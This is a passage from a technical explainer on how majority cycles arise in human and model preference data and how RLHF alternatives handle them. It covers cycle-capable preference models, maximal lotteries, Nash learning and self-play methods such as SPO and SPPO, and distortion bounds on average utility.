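The best large collection of human evidence is *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), which treats many sets of rankings, including sports results and rankings of cities, as elections. In 86% there is a Condorcet winner, and in another 8% some option ties at least one contest but loses none. In the remaining 6% every option loses to another, which guarantees a cycle. For city rankings the figures are 37%, 28% and 35%. The share of elections with a cycle may be higher, because an election with a winner can still have a cycle among the losers. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* says there is too little research to know how common majority cycles are in real elections, although researchers have found some in large ones.

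Majority cycles are easy to find when criteria, rather than people, act as the voters. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) uses six measures of language models, including accuracy, running time and output length, on MMLU, an exam benchmark with 57 subjects. In 51 subjects, at least one set of three measures produces a majority cycle among three models. The search covered every set of three measures, which makes a cycle easier to find.

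There seems to be no published measurement of how often the majority preferences of human annotators form cycles over a language model's responses. Measuring this requires many people to compare all three pairs of responses for the same prompt, so ordinary feedback data are poorly suited to it. Even a careful count could include false cycles. In the main example, 101 new people labelling each pair would produce one about 13% of the time.

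Researchers have more often measured cycles in the judgements of a single language model, which show how consistent one judge is but not whether a population's majorities form a cycle. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, assembled 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers but tested only language models for cycles. They asked each model about a pair three times and took its most frequent choice. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, varied the order in which they showed the responses and counted cases in which a model preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C.

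| Judge | Study | Rate of inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Jahan and colleagues | 4.7% |
| Llama-4 | Jahan and colleagues | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5 | Jahan and colleagues | 15.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Tripathi and colleagues | 10.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | Tripathi and colleagues | 7.6% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so these models are far from random. Some of their cycles may come from the order in which the responses in each pair were shown. If a judge sees A then B, B then C, and C then A, and always picks the first response, its choices form a cycle.

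All five judges are older models, and more capable ones may be more consistent. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 language models choose which of two questions to answer. Cycles were rarer in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67, or −0.60 after excluding models that strongly favoured options in one position. When the models chose between work tasks instead, the correlation after the same exclusion was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

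The rate of cycles in individual judgements can't be used as a substitute for the rate in majority preferences, or vice versa. In the cycle example, every individual is consistent, but the majorities form a cycle. Conversely, annotators who share one ranking but make random mistakes may each produce cycles, while the majorities of a large group reproduce the ranking.

### Preference models that can represent cycles

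A developer who wants to record a cycle needs something other than a single score for each response. One option is a model that takes two responses as input and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. It can represent any set of win rates, but comparing every pair among ten responses takes 45 evaluations instead of ten.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes an alternative that needs less computation, the General Preference Model. It gives each response a vector, or list of numbers, and a formula turns any two vectors into the log odds that people prefer the first response to the second. Swapping the responses reverses the sign. In the simplest version, the responses are points on a circle and each one beats those less than half a turn ahead of it, so three points spaced a third of a turn apart form a cycle.

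This version cannot represent a fourth response that beats all three. A response on the circle beats only those in the half-circle ahead of it, and the members of a cycle never fit inside half a circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that longer vectors help, but that for any fixed length some cycles still leave no room for a response that beats all their members. Their own model adds an ordinary score:

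log odds of preferring x to y = r(x) − r(y) + c(x, y)

Here r is the score and c is a cyclic part computed from vectors. A response that beats every member of a cycle can have a high score. In the cycle example, if each response's cyclic part averages zero, the scores are 0.30 for A, 0.39 for B and 0 for C. The cyclic part is 0.71 for A against B, B against C and C against A. The log odds that someone prefers A to B are then 0.30 − 0.39 + 0.71 = 0.62, which gives the correct 65%. B has the highest score, as in the Bradley–Terry fit, but the cyclic part is about eight times B's lead over A.

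The evidence that such models predict human preferences better is limited. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* tests the General Preference Model on four datasets of 216 to 363 cases each. It builds the cycles from existing ratings of honesty, helpfulness and other qualities by changing which quality decides each pair. These cases test whether the model can represent a cycle, but they don't show that people's overall preferences contain one.

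Huang and colleagues built a reward model on the small language model Gemma-2B-it and report a 1.23% gain over earlier models on RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models identify better responses. Their model did particularly well on questions with several equally good answers. This result is useful, but ties are different from cycles, and the improvement may come from the model's extra flexibility.

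Another approach explains a cycle as a mixture of several consistent orderings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fit several Bradley–Terry models at once:

P(x preferred to y) = w₁ · σ(r₁(x) − r₁(y)) + w₂ · σ(r₂(x) − r₂(y)) + …

The weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1, and each ordering has its own scores. The full model also allows for some random answers. Three orderings with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and widely spaced scores reproduce the cycle example almost exactly. Unlike the vectors, this description shows which groups could have produced the cycle.

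Chawla and colleagues applied the model to repeated choices by seven language models, which compared jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They first tested whether a single ordering with noise could explain the choices. Under such an ordering, if x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, x must beat z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The choices broke this condition more than chance would explain in nearly every case, even with the wording and order of the options held fixed. Preferences can break the condition without forming a cycle, as in the main example, where B beats C 80% of the time but A beats C only 55% of the time.

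They then hid all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the hidden comparisons from the rest. The mixture matched or beat a single ordering in most cases. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. But several orderings don't always reflect several sets of values. One model placed Denver third by population in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about Denver. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish multiple orderings from errors correlated across items.

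For human preferences, Chawla and colleagues used answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. The model produced three orderings, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The ordering with the largest weight tends to protect children and pregnant women, and the second tends to protect doctors, executives and people who obey the law. Disagreement of this kind could produce cycles, but they don't report how often majority cycles occur in the human answers, or any test of whether the mixture predicts hidden human answers better.

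## Choosing a lottery instead of a single winner

A preference model can represent a cycle, but the developer still has to decide which response the language model should give. Every response in the cycle example loses to another by majority. Instead of choosing a single winner, the developer can have the language model pick a response at random, using the probabilities from a maximal lottery. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on expected majority margin.

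### The game behind the maximal lottery

In a two-player game, each player names a response without seeing the other's choice. The second player then pays the first the majority margin of the first player's response over the second's. If the margin is negative, the first player pays the second instead. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. In the cycle example, the first player receives the following amounts.

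| First player names | Second names A | Second names B | Second names C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| B | −0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.20 | −0.50 | 0 |

A player who always names the same response will lose once the opponent notices. Choosing at random can prevent this. If the first player uses lottery p and the second uses lottery q, the first player's average payoff is

Σ p(x) · q(y) · margin(x, y)

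where the sum runs over all pairs of responses. The lottery p is maximal if this average is at least zero for every q. It is enough to check p against each single response, because the result against any lottery is an average of those results.

A maximal lottery exists for every finite set of responses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite zero-sum game has a value v. The first player has a lottery that guarantees an average payoff of at least v, and the second has one that holds the first player's average to at most v. In this game both players have the same options, and exchanging their choices reverses the sign of the payoff. The second player can therefore guarantee the same average as the first, so v must equal −v, which means v is zero. A lottery that guarantees an average of at least zero is maximal.

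Germain Kreweras described maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied them in detail in 1984. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) list several groups of economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists who later rediscovered them. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig also note that there is almost always only one maximal lottery, and always only one when an odd number of people each have a strict ranking. A computer can find it with a linear program.

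### Solving the two examples

Let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C in the cycle example. The lottery's expected margin is 0.20c − 0.30b against A, 0.30a − 0.50c against B, and 0.50b − 0.20a against C. None of these margins may be negative, so c must be at least 1.5b, a must be at least (5/3)c, and b must be at least 0.4a. The first two conditions imply that a is at least 2.5b, and the third implies that a is at most 2.5b. All three must therefore hold with equality, so the probabilities are 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.3 for C.

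| Opponent | Contribution of A (0.5) | Contribution of B (0.2) | Contribution of C (0.3) | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| B | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |
| C | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

No response beats this mixture, so no lottery over the responses does either. A would beat an even split by 0.033.

B wins under Borda's rule but gets the lowest probability in this lottery. In a cycle of three responses, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so B's probability is low because C beats A only narrowly. B's large win over C raises A's probability instead. A loses only to C, and since B beats C by a large margin, a small probability of B is enough to stop an opponent from gaining an advantage by choosing C.

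This method can raise an option's probability because some people rank it lower, which voting theorists call a failure of monotonicity. Suppose 15% of people change their order from B, C, A to C, B, A. B now beats C by only 0.20, and the other two margins stay the same. The lottery becomes 2/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 3/7 for C, so B's probability rises from 20% to about 29%.

In the main example, A beats both B and C. Any lottery that gives B or C some probability has a negative expected margin against A, so the maximal lottery gives A all the probability.

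### What the axioms guarantee

The same argument shows that maximal lotteries are Condorcet consistent, meaning that a Condorcet winner always gets all the probability. Liu and colleagues prove that when no votes tie and there is no Condorcet winner, the lottery gives positive probability to at least three responses. It cannot mix only two, because one of them would beat the other and so would beat the mixture.

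A language model can write so many responses that a Condorcet winner may be rare. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that majority rule can still narrow the choice to the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat everything outside it. If a user asks for a summary of the French Revolution, for instance, there might be many good summaries that each beat every bad one. A maximal lottery only picks responses from the Smith set. If it gave any probability to a response outside the set, the maximal lottery over the set alone would beat it.

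Fishburn observed that a response gets no probability if everyone prefers some other response to it. Moving its probability to the preferred response would give a lottery that beats the original.

Brandl and colleagues identify two properties that together single out maximal lotteries:

- Population consistency: if two separate groups of people each produce the same lottery, the combined group produces it too.
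- Composition consistency: if several responses are variants that everyone ranks next to each other, adding more variants doesn't change the probability of any other response. The variants share their total probability as they would if they were the only options.

The first property holds because the combined group's margins are a weighted average of the two groups' margins, so a lottery unbeaten in both groups stays unbeaten when they are combined. The second holds for exact clones. If a developer adds four paraphrases of A to the cycle example, and people are indifferent between the five versions, those versions get a total probability of 0.5, while B and C keep 0.2 and 0.3. In the main example, adding paraphrases of B made B lose under the standard fit, but it does not change the maximal lottery. Changing how often each pair appears in the data does not change the lottery either, as long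 as the developer still knows the win rates.

Borda's rule has the first property but not the second. Some rules that always choose the Condorcet winner have the second, but H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no such rule has the first unless it uses lotteries. Brandl and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule with both properties, given a few requirements such as continuity. They describe this as one possible resolution of the dispute between Borda and Condorcet. For a developer, the two properties mean that nobody can change the result by dividing annotators into panels that agree or by adding copies of an option to the pool.

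Maura-Rivero and colleagues go further and describe maximal lotteries as the only probabilistic rule that gets around Arrow's theorem. They rely on a 2020 result by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt, which adapts Arrow's conditions to lotteries and assumes that people's preferences over lotteries have a particular mathematical form. The method guarantees that some lottery is unbeaten, but collective preferences can still cycle. Each single response counts as a lottery, so comparisons by expected margin cycle among A, B and C.

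The choice between two responses can also depend on a third. If the developer removes C from the cycle example, A's probability rises from 50% to 100% and B's falls from 20% to zero, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Removing a response that has zero probability doesn't change the other probabilities.

### Near-copies and bare majorities

Halpern and colleagues warn that the guarantee for exact clones doesn't extend to near-copies, however close they are. Suppose A beats B by 50.5% to 49.5%, so the lottery always picks A. A slightly reworded version of B wins over 1% of people and so beats A by 50.5% to 49.5%. If the reworded version also beats B, the lottery always picks it instead. In a closer contest, an even smaller change in wording could have the same effect.

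When no contest is that close, near-copies do less damage. In the cycle example, a new version of A that 51% of people prefer to the original would receive A's entire probability of 0.5, but B and C would keep their probabilities if each did equally well against both versions. The wording would change, with little effect on the substance.

The B example also shows that a bare majority is enough to win. When there are only two responses, the one with 51% support gets 100% of the probability, as under ordinary majority voting. A lottery that gave each response its share of first choices would be proportional, but it would not choose a Condorcet winner outright. Maximal lotteries are random only when majorities conflict with one another.

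Margins also don't measure how strongly people feel. Even so, Halpern and colleagues report that, among rules based on anonymous comparisons, maximal lotteries have nearly the best possible worst-case guarantee on average utility.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A developer can solve a linear program for a few responses, but not for everything a language model might write. Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, trains a policy towards a solution of the same game. It has four steps:

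1. The developer fits a preference model to pairwise comparisons. For any prompt and two responses x and y, the model predicts P(x, y), the share of people who prefer x.
2. The developer uses this model to compare policies. P(π, π′) is the average share of people who prefer a response from policy π to one from policy π′.
3. The developer adds a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π₀. The payoff to π becomes P(π, π′) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀) + λ · KL(π′ ‖ π₀), so each policy pays for its own distance.
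4. The developer repeatedly updates the policy to do better against an opponent, usually a current or earlier version of itself. The target is a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can increase its payoff by changing alone.

Halpern and colleagues note that the game with the penalty has exactly one equilibrium. There, the policy gives each response y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(P(y, π)/λ)

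where P(y, π) is the win rate of y against responses from the trained policy itself. The formula has the same form as the one for standard RLHF, with this win rate in place of the reward. Standard RLHF uses a score that follows a response's win rate against the comparison pool. In Nash learning, the opponents change as the policy changes.

### When the result is a maximal lottery

According to Halpern and colleagues, the equilibrium equals the maximal lottery when the prompt is fixed, the number of responses is finite and there is no penalty. The penalty can change the result considerably. The table shows the equilibrium in the main example when the reference policy gives each response equally often.

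| Penalty weight λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (maximal lottery) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 99% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 40% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 38% | 26% |

With a strong penalty, B becomes more likely than A, although a majority prefers A to B. A's win rate against the policy exceeds B's by 0.05 − 0.30c, where c is now the policy's probability of giving C. B therefore has the higher win rate when c is more than one sixth, the same threshold as in the comparison pool under Borda's rule. A strong penalty keeps C common, so B still gains from beating it. In the cycle example, a λ of 0.1 changes the probabilities from 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 to about 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24, so B is no longer the least likely response.

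Training on many prompts can also make the learned policy differ from the maximal lottery. If a policy's responses to each prompt could be set separately, using the maximal lottery for every prompt would give the best average result. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so improving its answer to one may worsen its answer to another. Suppose a network can't distinguish between two prompts. On the first, 60% of people prefer A to B, and on the second, 90% prefer B to A. On average 65% prefer B, so the network learns to answer both prompts with B, although the maximal lottery for the first is A.

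The preference model must also be accurate. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that forced choices between two responses are good enough for this if indifferent people choose at random. If they tend to pick the first response shown, the recorded shares are wrong unless the developer randomises the order.

### Self-play methods

The methods in this family differ mainly in the opponent, the way they update the policy, and the preferences that determine the payoff.

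IPO, a method from 2024, trains a policy to beat one fixed opponent, but other policies may still beat it. If that opponent produces A, B and C equally often in the main example, B has the highest win rate against it, and B also wins under Borda's rule. Self-play replaces the fixed opponent with the policy being trained, so an advantage over C matters less as the policy produces C less often.

Self-play preference optimisation (SPO) does this with ordinary reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the developer draws several responses from the current policy and rewards each one with its average win rate against the others. According to the theory behind SPO, the final output should be an equal mixture of all the policies produced during training.

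SPPO, a later method with a similar name, replaces reinforcement learning with a regression. It estimates each response's win rate against samples from the current policy, then trains the new policy so that

log(new probability / old probability) = η · (win rate − 1/2)

as nearly as possible, where η sets the step size. A response that wins more than half the time becomes more common and one that wins less than half becomes rarer.

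Huang and colleagues' method, DSPPO, changes the payoff during training. Their preference model, described earlier, adds a cyclic part to an ordinary score. DSPPO gives the score extra weight at first and gradually restores the balance. In the setting they tested, the first round doubles the score and ignores the cyclic part. By the third round, the weights are about 1.58 for the score and 0.42 for the cyclic part, so the payoff still differs noticeably from the preferences the model has learned.

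### Testing the theory with colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. They asked it to name its favourite colour and trained it on 2,048 artificial comparisons drawn from populations with known rankings. They trained one copy with a reward model and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and another with SPO.

| Population | Reward model and PPO | SPO |
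|---|---|---|
| Three prefer blue to red, two prefer red to blue | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| The same five people, with green added | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three equal groups whose majorities form a cycle | One colour every time (green in the reported run) | Each colour about a third of the time |

The second row is the five-person example described earlier, where adding green makes red the Borda winner while blue still beats both other colours. The experiment confirms that this reversal still occurs after the full training process, and that self-play can avoid it.

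The third row is less informative because the maximal lottery in a symmetric cycle is an even split, and two features of the training push the policy towards an even split even without the game. Maura-Rivero and colleagues added an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, and made 10% of each SPO training batch an even sample of the three colours. A cycle with unequal margins, such as the one with a lottery of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, would show whether SPO finds the right probabilities or only spreads its choices evenly. The reward-based copy had no penalty for leaving the reference policy, so a tiny accidental difference in scores was enough to make it choose one colour every time.

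SPO also had an easier task than it would in practice, because it used the actual vote shares instead of a learned preference model and compared only three answers. The experiment therefore tests the aggregation rule but not whether a preference model can generalise to new text.

### A comparison on general tasks

Huang and colleagues trained language models on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and compared three preference models under self-play: a Bradley–Terry reward model, the General Preference Model, and their own model. They used SPPO with all three, and also used DSPPO with their own.

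With preference models built on Gemma-2B-it, their full method won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, after three rounds. The Bradley–Terry version won 40.9% and the General Preference Model version 42.1%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which adjusts for answer length, the full method scored 44.75%, 1.75 percentage points more than their preference model with ordinary SPPO.

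They also used the same preference models to train the larger Gemma-2-9B-it. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 38.38% before training, 48.79% after self-play with the Bradley–Terry model, and 52.20% with the full method. Three quarters of the total gain was therefore achieved with the Bradley–Terry model, which cannot represent cycles. The results with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the preference model were less consistent. In the second round, ordinary SPPO scored 8.42 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, while DSPPO scored 8.14.

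These results suggest that a richer preference model can improve general performance. They are weaker evidence that Nash learning is better than standard RLHF, because the reward-based version also used self-play. They also don't show that the policies approached a maximal lottery. The benchmarks measure how often GPT judges favored an answer, not whether the policy handled conflicting human majorities correctly.

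### Cost and convergence

In self-play, the opponents change throughout training, so the developer has to keep repeating the comparisons to estimate win rates. This takes a lot of compute with a preference model that reads two responses at a time, but the vector-based models described earlier avoid most of the extra computation. The developer still has to generate new responses in every round, but standard reinforcement learning requires that too.

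Convergence is a harder problem. In the cycle example, suppose self-play without a penalty starts from an even mixture. Against that mixture, A wins 51.7% of the time, B 53.3% and C 45%, so B's share grows fastest. Once B is common, A gains because it beats B, then C gains because it beats A, and then B gains again because it beats C. With the SPPO update, the policy circles the maximal lottery and moves slightly further from it at each step.

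The average of all the policies approaches the equilibrium. Huang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the amount by which another policy could beat this average shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds. Reducing it to a tenth therefore takes about a hundred times as many rounds. To use the average exactly, a developer would have to keep every version of the model and choose one at random for each answer. The benchmark results describe policies after two or three rounds, when this long-run guarantee offers little assurance.

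A penalty for leaving the reference policy can damp the circling and make training more stable, but it also moves the equilibrium away from the maximal lottery, as the table for the main example shows.

### Random answers and unresolved disagreement

A user may reasonably object if someone else asks the same question and gets a different answer. Brandl and colleagues acknowledge that lotteries would be highly controversial in elections such as the American presidential election. They think randomness is easier to accept in small, repeated decisions, such as where colleagues have lunch or which song an internet radio station plays next. The results even out for the group over many draws.

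Language models already choose their words at random in many settings, and they answer similar prompts many times. But the radio comparison applies only to people who ask repeatedly. Someone who asks one question about a medical decision gets one draw, and gains little from other users getting different answers. A developer could make a single draw and use the result for everyone, which would keep answers consistent but give users no variety over time.

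The lottery may involve little randomness. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations by Brandt and Seedig with up to 30 options, in which the lottery gave positive probability to fewer than four of them on average. It is unclear whether that holds for a language model's much larger set of responses.

A deeper objection is that randomising spreads a disagreement across draws without resolving it. In the cycle example, the lottery is unbeaten before the draw, but whichever response the model then draws, a majority would have preferred another one.

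The lottery still has an advantage over permanently choosing one response. A majority would have reason to demand a particular replacement for any single response, but no replacement beats the lottery on expected margin. The lottery also prevents anyone from picking the winner by ordering the votes or changing the mix of the comparison pool.

The lottery does not divide the answers in proportion to how many people favour each response. A, B and C are the first choices of 40%, 35% and 25% of the population, but they get 50%, 20% and 30% of the answers. The largest group's favourite gets more than its share, and B appears less often than C even though more people rank B first. A developer who wants a fair compromise between the groups would need some reason to use these probabilities other than the fact that nothing beats them.

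## How much strength of preference each method keeps

Borda's rule, majority rule and maximal lotteries all start from the share of people who prefer one response to another. Two populations can have the same share even if their preferences differ greatly in strength.

| Population | Prefer A | Prefer B | A's average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60%, by 0.1 | 40%, by 0.9 | 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = −0.30 |
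| Second | 60%, by 0.9 | 40%, by 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = +0.50 |

If everyone reports their true preference, A gets 60% of the votes in both populations. So any method that uses only the votes must make the same choice in both, even though B has the higher average utility in the first population and A has the higher average utility in the second.

### What mistakes reveal

Real annotators sometimes pick the response they value less, and they do so more often when they value the two almost equally. Suppose each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, so that someone who values A above B by g chooses A with probability σ(β · g), where β is the inverse temperature. At a β of 5, a person chooses their preferred response 62% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and 99% of the time when it is 0.9. Weak preferences therefore cancel out in the vote count much more than strong ones do.

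| β | A's share in the first population | A's share in the second population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 62% |
| 5 | 38% | 74% |
| 20 | 53% | 65% |
| 50 | 60% | 60% |

When β is 1 or 5, the majority agrees with average utility in both populations. By the time β reaches 50, people make so few mistakes that the two populations look almost the same again.

The main example has so far assumed that everyone reports their true order. With noisy answers, the winner depends on β.

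| β | A over B | A over C | B over C | Borda winner | Copeland winner and maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47.9% | 45.3% | 45.2% | C | C |
| 10 | 46.3% | 49.6% | 49.8% | B | C |
| 20 | 45.6% | 55.2% | 58.5% | B | B |
| 50 | 51.1% | 56.5% | 73.9% | B | A |
| No mistakes | 55% | 55% | 80% | B | A |

C has the highest average utility, and all three rules choose it when β is 5, although 80% of people value B more than C. Members of groups 1 and 2 care so little about the difference between B and C that they often choose C, while members of group 3 almost never choose B.

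Better annotation can therefore remove information about strength of preference. Training annotators to answer more carefully raises β, and could change the Copeland winner from C to B and then to A without changing anyone's preferences.

### Why unlimited comparisons are not enough

Mistakes would reveal average utility perfectly if the chance of choosing a response rose linearly with the gap, g. If each person chose A with probability 1/2 + g/2, A's share would be 35% in the first population and 75% in the second, which is one half plus half of A's average advantage in each case. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point to an older voting model that works this way. Each person votes for one option with a probability equal to their utility for it, so the number of votes an option receives is an unbiased estimate of its total utility.

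The logistic curve flattens out at large gaps. At a β of 5, a person with a gap of 1 cares ten times as much as a person with a gap of 0.1 but has only four times the effect on the vote.

Because of this compression, two options can have equal win rates even when their average utilities differ. Suppose β is 5, about 19.9% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, and everyone else values A at 0 and B at 0.1. A and B each win half of the comparisons, but A's average utility is 0.199 and B's is 0.080. Swapping each person's utilities for A and B leaves the comparisons evenly split but gives B the higher average, so the win rate can't show which option has the higher average.

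Halpern and colleagues state the general result that, unless the curve is a straight line, some pair of populations will produce the same win rate for two responses but different average gaps in utility. No method can then reliably find the response with the higher average utility from anonymous comparisons, even when there are only two responses, the data are unlimited and the developer knows the curve.

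### Distortion

A method that can't always find the best response may still guarantee a reasonably good one. Distortion measures this guarantee. It is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half of the best possible average.

Gölz and colleagues analyse distortion assuming that people's utilities lie between 0 and 1 in a common unit, that everyone has the same β, and that the developer has unlimited comparisons. The key step is to bound the logistic curve above and below by straight lines, because averaging a linear function's values gives the same result as applying the function to the average input.

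Let g be a person's utility for x minus their utility for y. At g = 0 the curve σ(βg) has a height of 1/2 and a slope of β/4. To the right of that point it bends downwards, so it stays below its tangent:

σ(βg) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) · g, when g ≥ 0

To the left it bends upwards, so it stays below the chord that joins its points at g = −1 and g = 0:

σ(βg) − 1/2 ≤ k · g, when g ≤ 0

The slope of the chord is k = σ(β) − 1/2, which is never more than β/4. Since no utility is negative, one inequality covers both cases:

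σ(βg) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) · u(x) − k · u(y)

Averaging over the population gives

P(x, y) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) · ū(x) − k · ū(y)

where P(x, y) is the share of comparisons that x wins against y. If x wins at least half of them, the left-hand side is not negative, and so ū(y) is at most D · ū(x), where

D = (β/4) / k = (β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

D is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.53 when β is 5, and 10 when β is 20. So when β is 5, the winner of a majority vote between two responses has at least 39% of the loser's average utility.

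The guarantee improves as people become more erratic, and D approaches 1 as β approaches zero. But the developer also needs more labels to detect the majority when answers are more erratic. With a β of 0.1, A's share in the first population is 49.25%, and the developer would need about 12,000 labels for a 95% chance of seeing a majority for B. With a β of 5, a few dozen labels are enough.

### The guarantee for each rule

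On average, a maximal lottery wins at least half of its comparisons against any response, including the one with the highest average utility. Applying the last inequality to each response that the lottery might draw, and averaging, gives

0 ≤ (β/4) · (average utility of the lottery) − k · (highest average utility)

The distortion of maximal lotteries is therefore at most D.

Gölz and colleagues also prove that D is the best possible guarantee when each person makes one comparison. They extend the example in which A and B split the vote evenly to many responses. One response is worth 1 to a small minority, and the others are each worth a little to everyone else. The groups are sized so that the vote between any two responses splits 50–50. All the responses look the same in the data, so any method can find the valuable one only by luck. With A and 99 responses like B, a random choice has an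 average utility of 0.081. A has 0.199, which is 2.45 times as high. This ratio approaches D as the number of responses grows and the majority's small utility shrinks.

When people make several comparisons each, the proof covers only methods that give a Condorcet loser a probability of at most 1/m, where m is the number of responses. A Condorcet loser is a response that loses every majority contest. In the main example, C is a Condorcet loser when nobody makes mistakes, yet it has the highest average utility. To improve on D, a method must sometimes choose such a response with a probability above 1/m.

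The guarantees for Copeland and Borda are weaker. Call the Copeland winner W and the response with the highest average utility V. If W does not beat V directly, W must beat some response Y that in turn beats V. Otherwise V would beat W and everything that W beats, and would have the higher Copeland score. Two steps follow:

- W beats Y, so ū(Y) is at most D · ū(W).
- W does at least as well against Y as V does. The tangent and the chord turn this into the statement that ū(V) − ū(Y) is at most D · ū(W).

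Adding the two shows that ū(V) is at most 2D · ū(W). Alipour and Goyal (2026) prove this bound for Copeland in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, and they get the same bound for Borda by averaging over all opponents. The Borda bound holds even if some responses appear more often than others in the comparison pool.

Gölz and colleagues had earlier proved a bound of D² for Borda. The newer bound, 2D, is smaller only when D is above 2, which happens when β is above about 3.8. At a β of 1, for example, D² is 1.17 and 2D is 2.16. D² also applies to Copeland, since W beats Y and Y beats V. The table uses whichever bound is smaller.

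| Rule | Distortion when β is 1 | Distortion when β is 5 | Approximate growth for large β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 1.08 | 2.53 | β/2 |
| Copeland | 1.08 to 1.17 | 2.53 to 5.07 | β |
| Borda | 1.12 to 1.17 | 3.48 to 5.07 | β |
| Most first choices | – | at least about 73, given 149 or more responses | exponential, given enough responses |

The last row is plurality voting, where the response that the most people rank first wins. It does badly because many equally good responses can split the vote, which lets a response win when only a small group ranks it first. Choosing one person at random and using their favourite also has a distortion that grows with the number of responses. Both rules ignore most of the information in people's rankings.

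Some of the lottery's advantage comes from choosing at random. Alipour and Goyal prove that any rule that always picks a single response, using only majority margins rounded to some fixed precision, has a distortion of at least about 5β/8 when β is large. Their proof uses a cycle of three responses whose rounded margins are all equal, so the rule has to pick one without any information about which is worst. Nobody yet knows the best guarantee for rules that always pick a single response.

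### A majority rule with a utilitarian guarantee

Maximal lotteries, a rule built on majority margins, have the best guarantee for average utility. This is surprising because they follow Condorcet's approach and their definition doesn't involve utility. Borda's rule at least takes into account how many responses a person places between two others, yet its guarantee is worse.

This is because the margins contain some information about intensity when people make mistakes. A maximal lottery must also at least tie with every response, including the one with the highest average utility, so the guarantee holds even if nobody knows which response that is. Borda's rule instead compares each response with the whole pool, so a response can win by doing well against opponents that nobody would want to choose.

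The guarantee depends on people making mistakes. D grows without limit as β grows, and if people never make mistakes there is no guarantee. If nobody makes mistakes in the main example, the lottery always picks A, which has the lowest average utility of the three. According to Gölz and colleagues, earlier work on the case without mistakes found that the distortion of any randomised rule must grow at least in proportion to the square root of the number of responses, even if each person's utilities are normalised.

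The size of β therefore matters in practice. Gölz and colleagues suggest that if a person choosing between responses worth 0 and 1 picks the worse one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and D about 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable. If the rate were one in 10,000, β would be about 9.2 and D about 4.6. These figures assume that everyone makes mistakes at the same rate.

### Training near a reference policy

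The bounds for Borda apply when the developer can choose any response. In practice, training keeps the policy near the reference policy, and this can make reward-based training much worse.

Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population like the following, where β is 10 and the responses are R, S and T.

| Share of people | Utility of R | Utility of S | Utility of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
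| 99.955% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

The average utilities are about 0.1 for R, 0.00045 for S and 1 for T. Nearly everyone prefers T to both R and S, so R wins only 0.035% of its comparisons with T. S wins 0.050%, because its few supporters almost always choose it. If T makes up nearly the whole comparison pool, these win rates determine the Borda scores, and S gets a higher reward than R.

This would do no harm if training could move the policy to T, which has the highest reward and the highest average utility. But suppose the reference policy splits almost all its probability evenly between R and S, and gives T so little that no policy within the permitted distance can make it common. The choice is then effectively between R and S, and training moves the policy towards S. Its average utility is about 1/220 of what R would have given. In populations of this kind, the ratio grows exponentially with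 β.

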